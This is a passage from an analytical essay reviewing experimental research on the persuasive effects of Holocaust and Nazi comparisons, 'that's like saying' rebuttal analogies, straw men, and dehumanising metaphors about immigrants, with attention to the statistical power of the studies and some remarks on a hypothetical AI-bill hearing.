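In the comparison group, where nobody used the word "genocide", 77 per cent of the Americans already thought that the war was probably or definitely genocide. Using the word raised this only to 80 per cent, though it made people surer of the label. Over 70 per cent also agreed that a government commits genocide if it tries to kill large numbers of civilians from a racial group to defeat a rebellion, which is a looser standard than the legal one.

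People may now use the word "genocide" even more loosely. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs (2026), an Israeli policy institute with a stake in the question, reported that most Americans it surveyed regarded Israel's conduct in Gaza as genocide. Respondents also applied the term, to varying degrees, to every other conflict on the institute's list. The institute concludes that the public misunderstands the term. But the list included only conflicts with many civilian deaths, so respondents may have been applying it consistently. Either way, if people use the word this widely, they learn little about a particular war from hearing it called genocide.

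The Flemish students, unlike the Americans, were judging a legal party whose positions on jobs and culture might have seemed ordinary, and the text pointed out something about those positions that they may not have considered. On this reading, a grave comparison is more persuasive when the listener has not yet noticed the relevant feature. The situation of the AI model bill's supporters is closer to the Flemish case, because most people don't start out thinking of model weights as dangerous.

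Nobody accused the Flemish students of anything, either. The researchers did not state the comparison because it was so contested, and left readers to make it on their own. A politician who tells voters that their party resembles Nazi collaborators, by contrast, gives them a reason to defend themselves.

The American and Flemish results may also be closer than they look. The American researchers calculated that they had a 94 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a point. That figure implies only slightly better than an even chance of detecting 0.3 points, and less than one chance in three of detecting 0.2, which is about what a president gained by citing history in the experiments of Blair and colleagues. The estimated effect on Flemish voting was 0.28. So comparisons with Nazism might shift opinion a little in both countries, and the American experiment would probably have missed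 the effect.

Even a listener who accepts a Nazi comparison may not draw the speaker's conclusion. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, the psychologists Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak asked American students who everyone else was if Saddam Hussein was Hitler. Students who matched President Bush with Churchill tended to match the United States with Britain, while those who chose Roosevelt tended to match it with the America of the 1940s. Britain went to war over Poland, but the United States stayed out for two more years, until Japan attacked it. An American who agrees that Congo is like the Holocaust can still think of the United States as a distant power with other worries.

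### Different lessons from the same event

People can draw opposite lessons from the Holocaust. In Israel, many conclude that Jews can rely only on themselves and need a strong state. Others conclude that Israel must help anyone who is persecuted. Ariely (2018), in *The burden of history(?)*, studied how these two lessons affect attitudes to African asylum seekers, most of whom came from Eritrea and Sudan.

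In an online survey of 500 Israeli Jews, most people accepted both the lesson of self-reliance and the lesson of helping others, and agreeing with one hardly predicted agreeing with the other. Support averaged 5.8 on a seven-point scale for self-reliance and 5.0 for helping others. People who believed more strongly in helping others were less willing to deport or detain asylum seekers, while people who believed more strongly in self-reliance were more willing. These links were about as strong as the link with being on the political right, and they remained after Ariely controlled for religion, politics and nationalism.

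Three experiments then tested whether a text could produce the same differences. The texts came from school materials. One, titled "Genocide: Not Just for Jews", mentioned the Nazis' Roma and Polish victims as well as Rwanda and Darfur. Another presented the Holocaust as unique in history.

In the first experiment, 298 people read one of these texts or a passage about computer studies, then answered questions about asylum seekers on a six-point scale, where higher scores meant harsher attitudes. The average was 3.54 after the text about many genocides, 3.70 after the text about uniqueness, and 4.02 after the passage about computers. Only the difference between 3.54 and 4.02 was statistically significant. Ariely questioned another 280 people before and after reading. The text about many genocides lowered the average from 3.37 to 3.20, while the text about uniqueness lowered it by 0.09, which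 could easily be chance.

The mention of Darfur might have reminded readers why some of the Sudanese had fled. So Ariely asked 320 more people whether Israeli hospitals should treat Syrians wounded in their country's civil war. Opposition averaged 2.63 after the passage about many genocides and 2.96 after the one about computers.

Reading about other genocides seems to make people a little more generous to outsiders, but the experiments don't show that the lesson of the text caused this. In a pilot study, the two texts moved readers' views of whether the Holocaust was unique in opposite directions. Yet both moved attitudes to asylum seekers in the same direction, and Ariely found no significant difference between them. Perhaps any reminder of the Holocaust makes attitudes more favorable than reading about computers does. The gap between secular and religious participants, about one point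 in the groups that read about the Holocaust, was much larger than the effect of any text.

These history lessons left readers to draw their own comparisons. A later study by the same author, *Historical analogies under dispute* (2022), used a real and explicit one. In 2018, when the Israeli government planned to forcibly deport asylum seekers, a group of Holocaust survivors wrote a letter comparing the asylum seekers' situation to that of Jews in the Holocaust. In a survey experiment during Holocaust Remembrance Day, some Israeli Jews accepted the comparison, some rejected it and some were ambivalent. Aspects of national identity explained these differences, but demographic factors such as age and education did not. People who took part in the day's commemorations were more likely to accept the comparison.

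Having survivors as the speakers must help, since nobody can easily accuse them of taking the Holocaust lightly, but even their letter divided people.

Holocaust survivors and their families don't draw the same lesson everywhere. In the United States, Wayne and Zhukov, in *Never Again*, found that survivors were the most supportive of helping refugees, followed by their descendants, particularly those who grew up discussing the Holocaust with relatives. But Wayne, Damann and Fachter (2025), in *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel*, surveyed 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them direct descendants of survivors, and found that family history made surprisingly little difference. They also analysed 98 school textbooks to see how Israelis learn about the Holocaust. A speaker who invokes the Holocaust relies on what the audience has already learned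 about its meaning from school and family.

### Covid rules and Nazi rule

During the Covid pandemic, some German protesters wore yellow stars like those the Nazis forced on Jews. One young woman, known as "Jana from Kassel", said she felt like Sophie Scholl, whom the Nazis beheaded for handing out leaflets against them. Others likened the virologist Christian Drosten to Josef Mengele, the SS doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz. The Dutch far-right party Forum for Democracy used its opposition to Covid rules to present itself as a victim of state power, according to *Holocaust Analogies, Conspiracy Theories, and Far-Right Victimhood*.

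The protesters could point to one real similarity. In the winter of 2021–22, German rules kept unvaccinated people out of restaurants and many shops, and the Nazis had barred Jews from public places. But unvaccinated people could end their exclusion by getting vaccinated, while Jews could do nothing to end theirs. The 2021–22 rules were also meant to prevent deaths.

Most Germans evidently did not equate Covid measures with Nazism. *Between Nazi Comparisons and Conspiracy Theories*, by Jost and Lamberty, reports a January 2022 survey by the research centre CeMAS, which analysed answers from 1,970 people in a sample chosen to match the population by age, gender and region. Almost 10 per cent agreed that the Covid measures and politics of the time were comparable with the Nazi period. Agreement was several times higher among non-voters and supporters of the far-right party Alternative for Germany.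 Only a clear minority of the party's supporters rejected the comparison. Younger people accepted it more often than older people did.

Of those who were very willing to protest, 37 per cent agreed with the comparison. That is nearly four times the national figure, though most of the group didn't agree. Jost and Lamberty fear that people who believe they live under a new Nazi regime will see violence as resistance. They think the belief and the willingness to act probably reinforce each other, and a single survey can't separate the two. Nor can it show that the comparison persuaded anyone, since people who hated the rules had good reason to agree with the harshest criticism of them.

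Jost and Lamberty also doubt that more history lessons would solve the problem. They argue that the protesters usually know the basic facts and make the comparison because they really see themselves as equally persecuted.

### Animals, abortion and civil rights

Campaigners also use comparisons with atrocities to argue that society overlooks a group of victims. In 2003 the animal rights organisation PETA toured an exhibition, "Holocaust on Your Plate", that showed photographs of concentration camp prisoners beside photographs of farmed animals. German courts banned a version of the campaign, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban. Others have compared animal farming to slavery.

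Comparing animals to victims of the Holocaust or slavery can raise the animals' moral status or demean the victims. A campaigner who says that a hen matters as a prisoner did is trying to raise the hen's status. But the Nazis called Jews vermin, and slave owners treated Black people as livestock, so the audience may hear the comparison as the same insult.

Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) found that telling people how animals resemble humans widened their moral concern, but telling them how humans resemble animals did not. The study did not use comparisons with atrocities, but it suggests that a campaigner should start from the prisoner's capacity to suffer and argue that the animal has it too. It doesn't support placing the photographs side by side and leaving viewers to choose the direction of the comparison.

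*A popular analogy that doesn't always work* (Religion News Service, 2011) described *180*, a widely shared film about abortion by the evangelist Ray Comfort. Comfort asks young people in the street about Hitler, compares abortion to the killing of the Jews, and shows some of them changing their minds. The film isn't good evidence that the comparison works, because Comfort edited it and chose whom to show. He also questioned people persistently on camera, and nobody asked them a month later whether they still held their new views.

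Several opponents of abortion thought that comparing it with the Holocaust damaged their cause. The law professor Teresa Collett pointed out that the American government doesn't order anyone to have an abortion, whereas the Nazi state organised the killing of the Jews. Cathleen Kaveny, who teaches law and theology, noted that the Nazis punished people who hid Jews, while Americans may freely help women to continue their pregnancies. Both also noted that the comparison implies too much. If the United States really were like Nazi Germany, its citizens would have good reason to overthrow the government, a remedy that hardly any campaigner supports.

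Comparisons between one group's mistreatment and another's have done better in experiments. Clarissa Cortland and colleagues (2017) ran five with members of disadvantaged groups. Connecting the discrimination their own group had faced with that faced by another group made participants warmer towards the other group and more supportive of policies that would help it. Discrimination is a milder comparison than slavery, and participants were hearing that others had suffered as they had, not that they resembled slave owners. People who identify with the victims in a comparison have far less to resent than people who are cast as the perpetrators.

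### Do such comparisons wrong the victims?

In *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous*, Friedberg, a historian at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, objects to the comparisons whether or not they persuade. She complains that Americans on the left and right use Nazi terms to attack any policy they dislike. Conservatives had compared teenagers campaigning for gun control to the Hitler Youth, and critics of the government had compared its treatment of migrants to Auschwitz. For people still alive, she writes, these events are the murder of a baby or the arrest of parents who never came back, and using them to win an argument "demeans the memory of the dead". She also thinks that turning the Holocaust into a simple story of good and evil hides the ordinary choices that made it possible.

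The complaint that Holocaust comparisons disrespect the dead would stand even if experiments showed that the comparisons always persuade, because it concerns what speakers owe to people whose suffering they use to make a point.

Another worry is that careless comparisons make the Holocaust seem less serious. A listener who thinks of a mask rule as a nuisance, and hears it compared to Nazi rule, could conclude that Nazi rule was also just a nuisance. There is little direct evidence on how often that happens. Ariely's pilot study found that reading about other genocides made people less inclined to think the Holocaust unique, but people can believe that Rwandans also suffered genocide without thinking the Holocaust was any less terrible. Ariely also cites research by Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe (2005), in which people judged the perpetrators less harshly when they read about the Holocaust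 as an example of general human cruelty.

In June 2019, after the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called migrant detention centres on the southern border "concentration camps" and used the phrase "Never Again", the museum went much further than Friedberg had. It rejected all efforts to create analogies between the Holocaust and other events, "whether historical or contemporary", in a statement reproduced in Religion News Service's *Yes, the Holocaust is unique. But, exactly how unique?* (2019).

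Hundreds of scholars, many of them Holocaust specialists, asked the museum to withdraw its statement. In *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum*, published in The New York Review of Books, they wrote that the museum's position made learning from the past "almost impossible". They accepted that people often distort the Holocaust, but said that teaching about it is meant to alert the public to similar dangers, which nobody can do without pointing to similarities. The historian Peter Gordon argued, as summarized in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Need for Analogy* (2020), that "Never Again" means nothing if nobody may compare, because an event that resembles no other can't happen again.

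The journalist Masha Gessen compared Gaza to a Nazi ghetto, and critics replied that Gaza had no death camps. According to *Holocaust Remembrance and the Ethics of Comparison* in The Massachusetts Review, Gessen answered that people compare in order to prevent what they know can happen. A warning has to come while the two cases still differ, because it is too late once the death camps exist.

The scholars are right about the museum's rule, because it would forbid the comparison with Rwanda as firmly as the comparison with a mask. Gessen's argument is also sound, but it makes a bad comparison hard to refute, since a speaker can answer every difference by saying "not yet". Governments have detained migrants in many countries, and genocide has rarely followed, so resemblance to an early stage of the Holocaust is usually weak evidence that genocide will follow. The moral judgment doesn't depend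 on that prediction. If it was wrong in 1933 to lock people up without trial because of who they were, it is wrong now.

Ocasio-Cortez's critics could have asked whether she meant the early concentration camps or the later murders. Concentration camps existed before the Nazis, and the Nazis opened their first ones eight years before they began the systematic murder of Jews. But she used the phrase "Never Again", which refers to the murders and made it easy to ignore her narrower claim about concentration camps.

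The public may be more careful with Holocaust comparisons than experts fear. Scholars had accused activists of making such comparisons carelessly and out of self-interest. In *Public Opinion about Comparisons to the Holocaust*, Bischoping and Kalmin (1999) used a national survey to find out which events Americans compared to the Holocaust. The comparisons mostly fit elements of the United Nations' definition of genocide.

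### Does the comparison end the argument?

Friedberg adds that careless Holocaust analogies shut down thoughtful discussion. This is also Kuzmina's main criticism in *Dead-end of Argumentation* (2024). Kuzmina argues that speakers often use the analogy without explaining it, perhaps because they lack a better argument, so the disagreement gets no closer to a resolution.

Kuzmina examined 13 tweets and 8 articles from 2022 and early 2023, on subjects from Ukraine to abortion, and concluded that most of the analogies in them were unreasonable. In one tweet, an American journalist said that Reinhard Heydrich, an architect of the Holocaust, was an early head of the international police agency Interpol. The journalist was evidently attacking American police, but never explained what Heydrich's job had to do with them, so readers had no argument to consider.

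Another of the examples worked better. When the Dutch government wanted to send Franc Weerwind, a minister descended from enslaved people, to Suriname in connection with Dutch slavery there, a critic said this was like asking a Jew to make excuses for the Holocaust. Kuzmina thinks the comparison holds in the relevant respect, since in both cases the state would be giving the descendants of victims the job of answering for the crime. But she faults it for using the Holocaust where a plain statement would have done. Someone who disagreed with the comparison could reply, for example, that Weerwind would have been speaking as a minister of the state that owed the apology, and could have refused.

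Mentioning the Holocaust doesn't by itself end an argument, but speakers often end one by mentioning it and then saying nothing else. Kuzmina studied what people wrote but not how others replied, and 21 examples are too few to show how often discussion breaks down.

A speaker can also lose the argument by having to apologise for the comparison. At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, said that leaders who failed to act would later be judged more harshly than the politicians who had ignored Nazi Germany. He withdrew the remark the same day and said that it was never right to make comparisons with Nazi atrocities. By the evening the news was about his apology, though he could have criticised leaders who ignore a known danger without mentioning the Nazis.

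## How do people react to "that's like saying..."?

A comparison can make a speaker unpopular even if it doesn't mention Nazis or any other atrocity. One common kind is the reply that begins "that's like saying...", in which the speaker likens an opponent's claim to something absurd. Communication researchers Bryan Whaley and Rachel Holloway named it the rebuttal analogy. In *"Rebuttal" analogy* (1996), they wanted to separate it from analogies that explain or express something, because scholars had long called analogies persuasive on very little evidence and without saying which type they meant. Experiments since then suggest that people think less of a speaker who uses a rebuttal analogy, but not that it persuades more people than a plain version of the argument.

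### An argument and an insult in one sentence

In *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy*, Whaley describes "that's like saying..." as both a counterargument and an insult. It counters a claim by getting listeners to apply something they already accept about a familiar case to the claim under dispute. It also belittles whoever made the claim, usually someone who isn't there, by implying that they missed the obvious. Whaley thinks speakers choose the form largely for the insult, since they could use more respected kinds of argument if they only wanted to make the point.

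Some published examples are barely insulting. One person complained that having only a tablet to treat vomiting was like treating diarrhoea with a suppository. The analogy holds because in both cases the body may expel the drug before it can work.

Other analogies are nearly all insult. In 1992 Richard Darman, the White House budget director, attacked Bill Clinton's plan for reducing the deficit, and the journalist Al Hunt asked whether that wasn't a little like the Boston Strangler criticising street crime. Darman had overseen enormous deficits. That may make him a hypocrite, but it doesn't show whether Clinton's plan was good.

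The same year, Lee Iacocca, who ran Chrysler, responded to Japanese carmakers' claim that the American industry's problems were its own fault. He said that was like blaming the US Army and Navy for Pearl Harbor because they weren't ready. He evidently expected listeners to find such blame absurd, but the government did blame the army and navy commanders in Hawaii, and removed both within two weeks. He was also treating the sale of cars Americans prefer as something like a military attack.

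Politicians still have good reasons to like the form. Whaley and Holloway (1997), in *Rebuttal Analogy in Political Communication*, point out that the speaker leaves part of the argument unstated, so the audience fills it in from common sense. The absurd case also gets a laugh, and the analogy creates a personal confrontation in a few words, which suits television news.

### What the listener has to supply

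One example from this research is aimed at people who would rather keep using coal and oil than invest in solar power. The speaker tells them that this is "like volunteering to urinate in your drinking water", and gives only the two cases. The listener has to work out something like this:

1. Burning fuel spoils something we depend on, as urinating spoils the water.
2. We don't have to do it, because we could develop solar power.
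3. Only a fool spoils what he depends on when he doesn't have to.
4. So we should develop solar power, and people who disagree are fools.

The third step is the problem. Someone who fouls his own drinking water gains nothing and suffers all the harm, whereas someone who drives to work gets there and spreads the harm over billions of people, many of them not yet born. That is why sensible people burn fossil fuels. If they are doing wrong, they are more like a factory owner who dumps waste into a river that other people drink from, and the right accusation is selfishness. The comparison instead accuses them of stupidity, which they can easily deny. It also leaves out the cost of solar power, since not urinating in a glass is free.

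The example is absurd because it is ironic. A person volunteers for something anyone would try to avoid. A speaker can choose a less ironic case, such as "like heating the house with the windows open," which also accuses people of waste but describes something most of us have done at some time. Three experiments support the idea that speakers can control how strongly the remark works as an argument and as an attack by varying how ironic the source case is. If a more absurd case strengthens both, a speaker who wants a stronger argument must also deliver a stronger insult.

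### What audiences think of the speaker

In *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), Whaley tested how rebuttal analogies affect the speaker's reputation. Participants received one of four messages, either with a rebuttal analogy or with the same rebuttal put another way. Those who received the analogy thought the speaker less ethical and less competent.

The drop in perceived competence is the more surprising result. When Blair and colleagues had a president cite Munich or the Cuban Missile Crisis, respondents rated the president as more competent and knowledgeable. Drawing a lesson from history makes a speaker seem knowledgeable, but saying "that's like treating diarrhoea with a suppository" shows no special knowledge, and people may suspect that a speaker who jokes about an opponent's argument has no answer to it.

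Whaley and Wagner (2000), in *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages*, used the same design to test whether the analogy hurt the argument as well as the speaker. Participants found the speaker who used the analogy less likable. The analogy also affected their thoughts in response to the message and their recall of the arguments, but the researchers detected no significant difference in attitude between the two groups.

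Earlier research had dealt largely with European Americans, so another experiment tested the two kinds of message on 200 African American women. They too rated the speaker who used the analogy as less polite, and they rated the analogy as less ethical than the literal wording. Only about 25 women read each of the eight messages.

These experiments are about 25 years old and come mostly from one small circle of researchers, and nobody appears to have rerun them with a large modern sample. They are decent evidence that rebuttal analogies annoy people, but they could easily have missed a small gain or loss in persuasion. An experiment with 100 people in each of two groups has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and differences between two ways of wording a message are usually much smaller. Detecting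 a difference of 0.2 with the same reliability takes about 800 people in total, and few laboratory studies of that period had so many.

### "Why are there still monkeys?"

The closest modern test concerns replies to a slogan used against evolution: "If people are descended from monkeys, then why are there still monkeys?" Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, first collected 100 replies from Twitter that argued against the slogan or the person who posted it. Of these, 42 contained an insult to that person, 32 contained an explanation of something about evolution, and 28 contained an analogy, with some replies containing more than one of these. Most of the analogies copied the slogan's form, for example "If you are descended from your grandparents, why do you still have cousins?"

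The researchers then recruited 505 Americans, about half of whom accepted that humans had developed from earlier species. Each person used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate the slogan, one literal reply and two analogies on whether they could see the point, how effective the reasoning was and how much it persuaded them.

Literal replies scored about 20 points higher than analogies on average. They did better on all three questions, both among people who accepted evolution and among people who didn't. Those who didn't accept evolution rated the literal replies about as effective and persuasive as the slogan. Analogies that copied the slogan's wording scored about four points lower than the other analogies.

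Some writers on Twitter had tried to argue from creationists' own beliefs by asking why, if God made people from dirt, there is still dirt. These religious comparisons scored about five points lower than those about family or technology. People who accepted evolution also tended to rate them lower, so offense among creationists can't fully explain the gap.

A simpler explanation is that people didn't get the point, or had to work too hard to get it. The question about cousins is a good argument only to a reader who sees that the cousins stand for monkeys and the grandparents for an ancestor that humans and monkeys share. Someone who misses this sees a silly question with an obvious answer.

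But some of the literal replies also used analogies. One told readers that monkeys are "more like our cousins than our ancestors", and another that evolution is "more like a tree" than a straight line. Little and Sulik therefore found a difference between comparisons that state their point and comparisons that leave readers to work it out. This finding is more useful to a speaker than a general warning against analogy.

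The study covers one slogan, and it recorded how participants rated the replies without checking whether their views of evolution had changed. The ratings are still some evidence of persuasion, since Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the arguments people rated as persuasive moved opinion more. The 20-point gap is also large for a study of wording.

### Why it sounds like a straw man

Rebuttal analogies easily become straw men, distorted versions of an opponent's view that are easier to attack than the real one. Whaley gives an example from a 1993 television programme. The sociologist Henry Steadman said that a few outrageous insanity cases get a lot of press coverage, so the public wrongly assumes that most insanity cases are like them. The psychiatrist Abraham Halpern replied that this was like saying nuclear leaks aren't very serious because they don't occur very often. But Steadman had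 said that the notorious cases were untypical, not that they didn't matter.

A speaker who says "that's like saying X" presents X as a version of the opponent's claim, and X has to be absurd for the reply to work. To judge whether this is fair, listeners must identify the principle that connects X to the original claim and decide whether the opponent relies on it. Listeners who don't do this notice only that the speaker has attributed an absurd claim to the opponent. One of van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules for discussion forbids attacking views that nobody has put forward, because people who do so end up talking past each other.

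Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, treats speakers as committed to whatever they take for granted and can't take back without becoming inconsistent. This suggests asking whether the opponent could disown the principle and keep the claim. Steadman could, by agreeing that rare disasters matter but saying that these cases are not typical. Someone who asks why there are still monkeys can't, because the question makes no sense unless a new species has to replace its ancestor. Halpern's comparison was therefore a straw man, and the one about cousins was a sound reductio, even though readers didn't much like it.

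Younis also ran three experiments, with 200 people in each, on the effects of misrepresenting an opponent. Participants read six dialogues about which of two charities to support. Speaker A gave two reasons for one charity, and speaker B replied with a reason for the other. B's reason was the same in every version of a dialogue, but before giving it, B summarised A's reasons fairly, distorted them, or did neither.

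Participants trusted B less after a distortion, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale compared with when B offered no summary, and by 0.39 points compared with a fair one. They also found B's reply less reasonable, by 0.67 and 0.74 points respectively. But the distortion had no detectable effect on whether they agreed with B or which charity they would choose. The estimated effect on agreement was 0.03 points, plus or minus about a quarter of a point. A fair summary didn't help B, perhaps because B never answered the arguments in it.

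Participants seem to have judged B's manners separately from B's reason, which Younis thinks was quite reasonable. The distortions in these dialogues were paraphrases, not absurd comparisons, so the results apply to rebuttal analogies only when listeners hear them as distortions. Few people feel strongly about a choice between two charities, and an audience that is already angry about AI might be less fair-minded.

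Other experiments on straw men have had mixed results. George Bizer and colleagues (2009) asked people to choose between two invented political candidates, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate when participants thought the election was in a distant state and so had little reason to read carefully. Jennifer Schumann and colleagues (2019, 2021), studying arguments in French, found that people agreed less with speakers who distorted an opponent's view than with speakers who didn't. They objected more when the speaker introduced the distortion with *puisque* ("since"), perhaps because the word signalled that the speaker was attributing a view to someone. "That's like saying..." might give an even clearer signal, though these experiments didn't test it.

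### Does disliking the speaker sink the argument?

People's dislike of a speaker who uses these comparisons does not show that the comparisons fail to persuade. Whaley and Wagner found that people disliked such speakers, but did not find that the comparisons failed, and Younis found the same. Research on other ways of annoying an audience has had similar results.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message from a likable or an unlikable person who gave either two arguments or six. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments, and the person's likability made no difference to them. Those who expected to discuss something else were swayed by how much they liked the person. A legislator who has to vote on a bill should therefore be less influenced by dislike of a speaker than someone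 watching a clip of the hearing.

In *Do the right thing*, an experiment with 610 people, corrections of false claims on social media reduced mistaken beliefs whether the tone was rude, friendly or neutral. The finding may not apply to rebuttal analogies, because a factual correction includes evidence that can persuade people whatever the tone, while a rebuttal analogy often contains only the comparison.

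The evidence on anger is less clear. In one experiment in *Fret not thyself*, readers thought an angry writer less likable and less competent than one who merely disagreed, but anger had no significant effect on persuasion. The estimated gap in persuasion was about a third of a standard deviation, which isn't trivial, but the experiment had only about 37 people in each group and couldn't distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

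Sometimes people are less persuaded by a speaker they dislike. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* examined expert evidence in a sentencing decision. Its results suggest that people may discount good evidence from a dislikable expert until it has about as much influence as weaker evidence from a likable one. Even so, better evidence persuaded people more than worse evidence, however likable the expert was.

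So an unpopular speaker can still persuade listeners who care about the question and can judge the reasons for themselves. Being disliked does more harm when listeners have to take the speaker's word. A mocking comparison may not hurt the witness who supports the AI bill while the argument is about principles. But when the committee later asks how easily somebody could misuse the model, most members won't be able to check the answer, and they will have less reason to believe it if they have already decided that the witness is unfair. Younis also raises the possibility of delayed harm, which an experiment that ends after one exchange can't detect.

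The comparison can also lose the speaker time. The linguist Louis de Saussure has pointed out that people whose views are distorted go on the defensive and explain what they meant, when they might have given further reasons. That suits a speaker who wants to use up time, but not a witness who has five minutes and wants the committee to talk about model weights.

### Putting one into plain words

In March 1988 the Nicaraguan government and the Contras, US-backed rebels, had just agreed to a ceasefire. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, raised the possibility of a quick vote in Congress on military aid if the ceasefire broke down. Jim Wright, the speaker of the House, said that was like discussing the terms of a divorce during the wedding.

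Wright was attacking the principle that it does no harm to prepare openly for an agreement to fail while the parties are still trying to make it work. Acting on this principle may cause the agreement to fail. Wright could have said plainly, "If Congress arranges a vote on weapons now, the rebels will have less reason to compromise, and the government will have less reason to trust them. We would be helping to wreck the ceasefire."

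Shultz can answer the plain version. He might say that the government will keep its promises only if it expects the aid to resume when it breaks them. This is a disagreement about how the two sides will behave, so members of Congress could ask people who know Nicaragua who is right. They couldn't check the wedding comparison this way. The comparison is also weak because many couples agree on divorce terms before they marry and then stay married. The plain version also avoids suggesting that Shultz lacks common sense.

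If Wright had made the point plainly, the joke would have been lost, and probably the news coverage too. The Associated Press reported the line about the wedding, which takes about four seconds to say, but a reporter would have had to shorten the plain version. Listeners would also have lost the small pleasure of seeing the point for themselves. The plain version gives opponents more to attack, which is good for the discussion but not always for the speaker.

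A speaker who wants to keep the comparison can add the reason for it: "You don't discuss divorce terms at a wedding, because it tells the other person you expect to leave. A vote on weapons would tell Nicaragua the same thing." Little and Sulik's results support this version over the joke alone, because their best-rated replies included comparisons with an explanation. Adding the reason takes about ten seconds, and Shultz can still reply that the threat of aid will hold the ceasefire together, if he thinks so.

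## Who is put off by extreme language, and who is rallied?

Wright's joke about the wedding is unlikely to have hurt anyone much. Comparisons that insult a whole class of people draw fiercer objections, though not from everybody. In 2015 David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, told a television interviewer about "a swarm of people coming across the Mediterranean". Harriet Harman of the Labour Party replied that he should remember he was talking about people, not insects. The *Express* newspaper thought "swarm" was entirely the right word.

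Hart, in *Animals vs. Armies* (2021), calls such wording extreme metaphor, meaning that it is obviously figurative and inflammatory. An extreme metaphor contains less of an argument than an extreme analogy does. Cameron, for example, gave no reason to think that people in boats resemble bees. But researchers have tested extreme metaphors on several kinds of voter, which they have rarely done with comparisons to slavery or the Holocaust. Nearly all of the metaphor experiments are about immigration.

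### Swarms and armies

Linguists who analyse political speech have often assumed that metaphors describing migrants as an army or as vermin shape what people think. On this view, the army metaphor makes it seem sensible to send soldiers to the border, and the vermin metaphor makes it seem sensible to worry about disease. Hart tested this assumption in August 2019 by showing 170 British adults the headline and first paragraph of an invented news report. One version described a plague of immigrants swarming and crawling into the country, another described an army of immigrants invading and marching in, and the third described a line of immigrants coming in.

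Participants then rated their agreement with eight hostile statements from 1 to 9. Half the statements matched the animal version, such as "Immigrants are a threat to the health of the country", and half matched the army version, such as one in favour of using the military to defend the borders. The animal metaphors did not specifically increase support for quarantine, nor did the army metaphors specifically increase support for using soldiers. Agreement averaged 4.15 after the animal version, 4.04 after the army version and 4.53 after the plain version.

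Hart concludes that the metaphors backfired, but the evidence for this is thin. He counted the gap of 0.44 points as significant because he set a lenient threshold and, judging by the figures, used a one-sided test, even though he had predicted a gap in the opposite direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time if the metaphors had no effect. The plain version was also calmer in other ways, describing migrant numbers as "unprecedentedly high" instead of "dangerously high". The result does count against the original assumption that the metaphors increase hostility, because figures like these would be surprising if the metaphors had raised it by more than about 0.2 points.

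The experiment included too few conservatives to show who was put off. More than half the participants placed themselves on the liberal side of the scale and only about 35 on the conservative side. Conservatives agreed with the hostile statements far more than liberals did (5.45 against 3.51). Hart found no sign that the metaphors affected the two groups differently, but with about a dozen conservatives reading each version, he was unlikely to detect a difference.

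Other experiments have found the opposite. Hart describes one by Stephen Utych (2018), in which some Americans read that illegal immigration was a disease and a poison in the body of the nation. They felt more disgust and anger towards immigrants, and had harsher attitudes to immigration, than people who read a negative text without the metaphor. Milder metaphors also seem to work more often than not. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs concepts*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), concludes that political metaphors generally move beliefs and attitudes in the intended direction. The low average rating that British respondents gave to metaphors doesn't contradict this, because they were choosing between metaphors and other kinds of argument, such as appeals to cost.

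*When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) summarises an American experiment by McCubbins and Ramirez (2023) that may help explain the disagreement. Likening immigrants to animals and vermin raised support for privately run immigrant detention centres among people prejudiced against Latinos, but not among others. Republicans who read the dehumanising language became more opposed to the centres. The language therefore appealed to people with that prejudice, not to the right in general.

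### A "gang" of asylum seekers

Two Dutch experiments, with 411 and 407 participants, were large enough to roughly compare different kinds of voters. *When Figurative Frames Decrease Political Persuasion* (2021) reports both, and Boeynaems's doctoral thesis, *Figurative Framing in Political Discourse* (2019), gives the full wording and further results.

Participants read a short statement calling for stricter asylum policy. In the plain version in the second experiment, a group of asylum seekers had disadvantaged the country. The second version used a metaphor, in which a "gang" had "robbed" the country. The third used exaggeration instead, with an enormous group and an unprecedented problem. The fourth combined the two, with an organised gang that had plundered the Netherlands. The first experiment used the same design with fortune seekers and a pot of gold. Participants then rated the policy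 and the politician, and said how likely they were to vote for the politician.

Among the 657 of 818 participants who did not support a right-wing populist party, both metaphors and exaggeration backfired on every measure. Boeynaems's test statistics imply that the metaphors lowered support for the policy by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, willingness to vote for the politician by 0.3, and opinion of the politician by 0.4, while exaggeration lowered each by about 0.2. These losses are small to moderate, but the evidence for them is much stronger than for Hart's. As with rebuttal analogies, the speaker's reputation suffered most, but here support for the policy fell too.

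The remaining 160 or so participants supported populist parties, and the wording had no detectable effect on them. That doesn't rule out an effect, because with about 80 people hearing a metaphor and 80 not, the experiments could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

Boeynaems therefore recruited only such voters for a third experiment. The 410 participants favoured either Geert Wilders's Freedom Party or Forum for Democracy, and their average age was 60. They read the statements about robbery and answered on scales from 0 to 100.

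These voters liked the politician whatever the wording. Their average likelihood of voting for him was about 83 without a metaphor and 80 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support for the policy was above 85 in every group. Because these ratings were already near the top of the scale, they had little room to rise, so the experiment was better able to detect a loss of support than a gain.

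The claim that extreme wording drives away weak supporters comes from a second step in the analysis. The researchers asked how extreme and exaggerated the statement seemed. Metaphors raised that rating by about 11 points, and people who found the statement more extreme were less willing to vote for the politician, by roughly 0.43 points for each point of extremity. Multiplying the two gives the loss that runs through seeming extreme:

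11.4 × 0.43 ≈ 4.9 points

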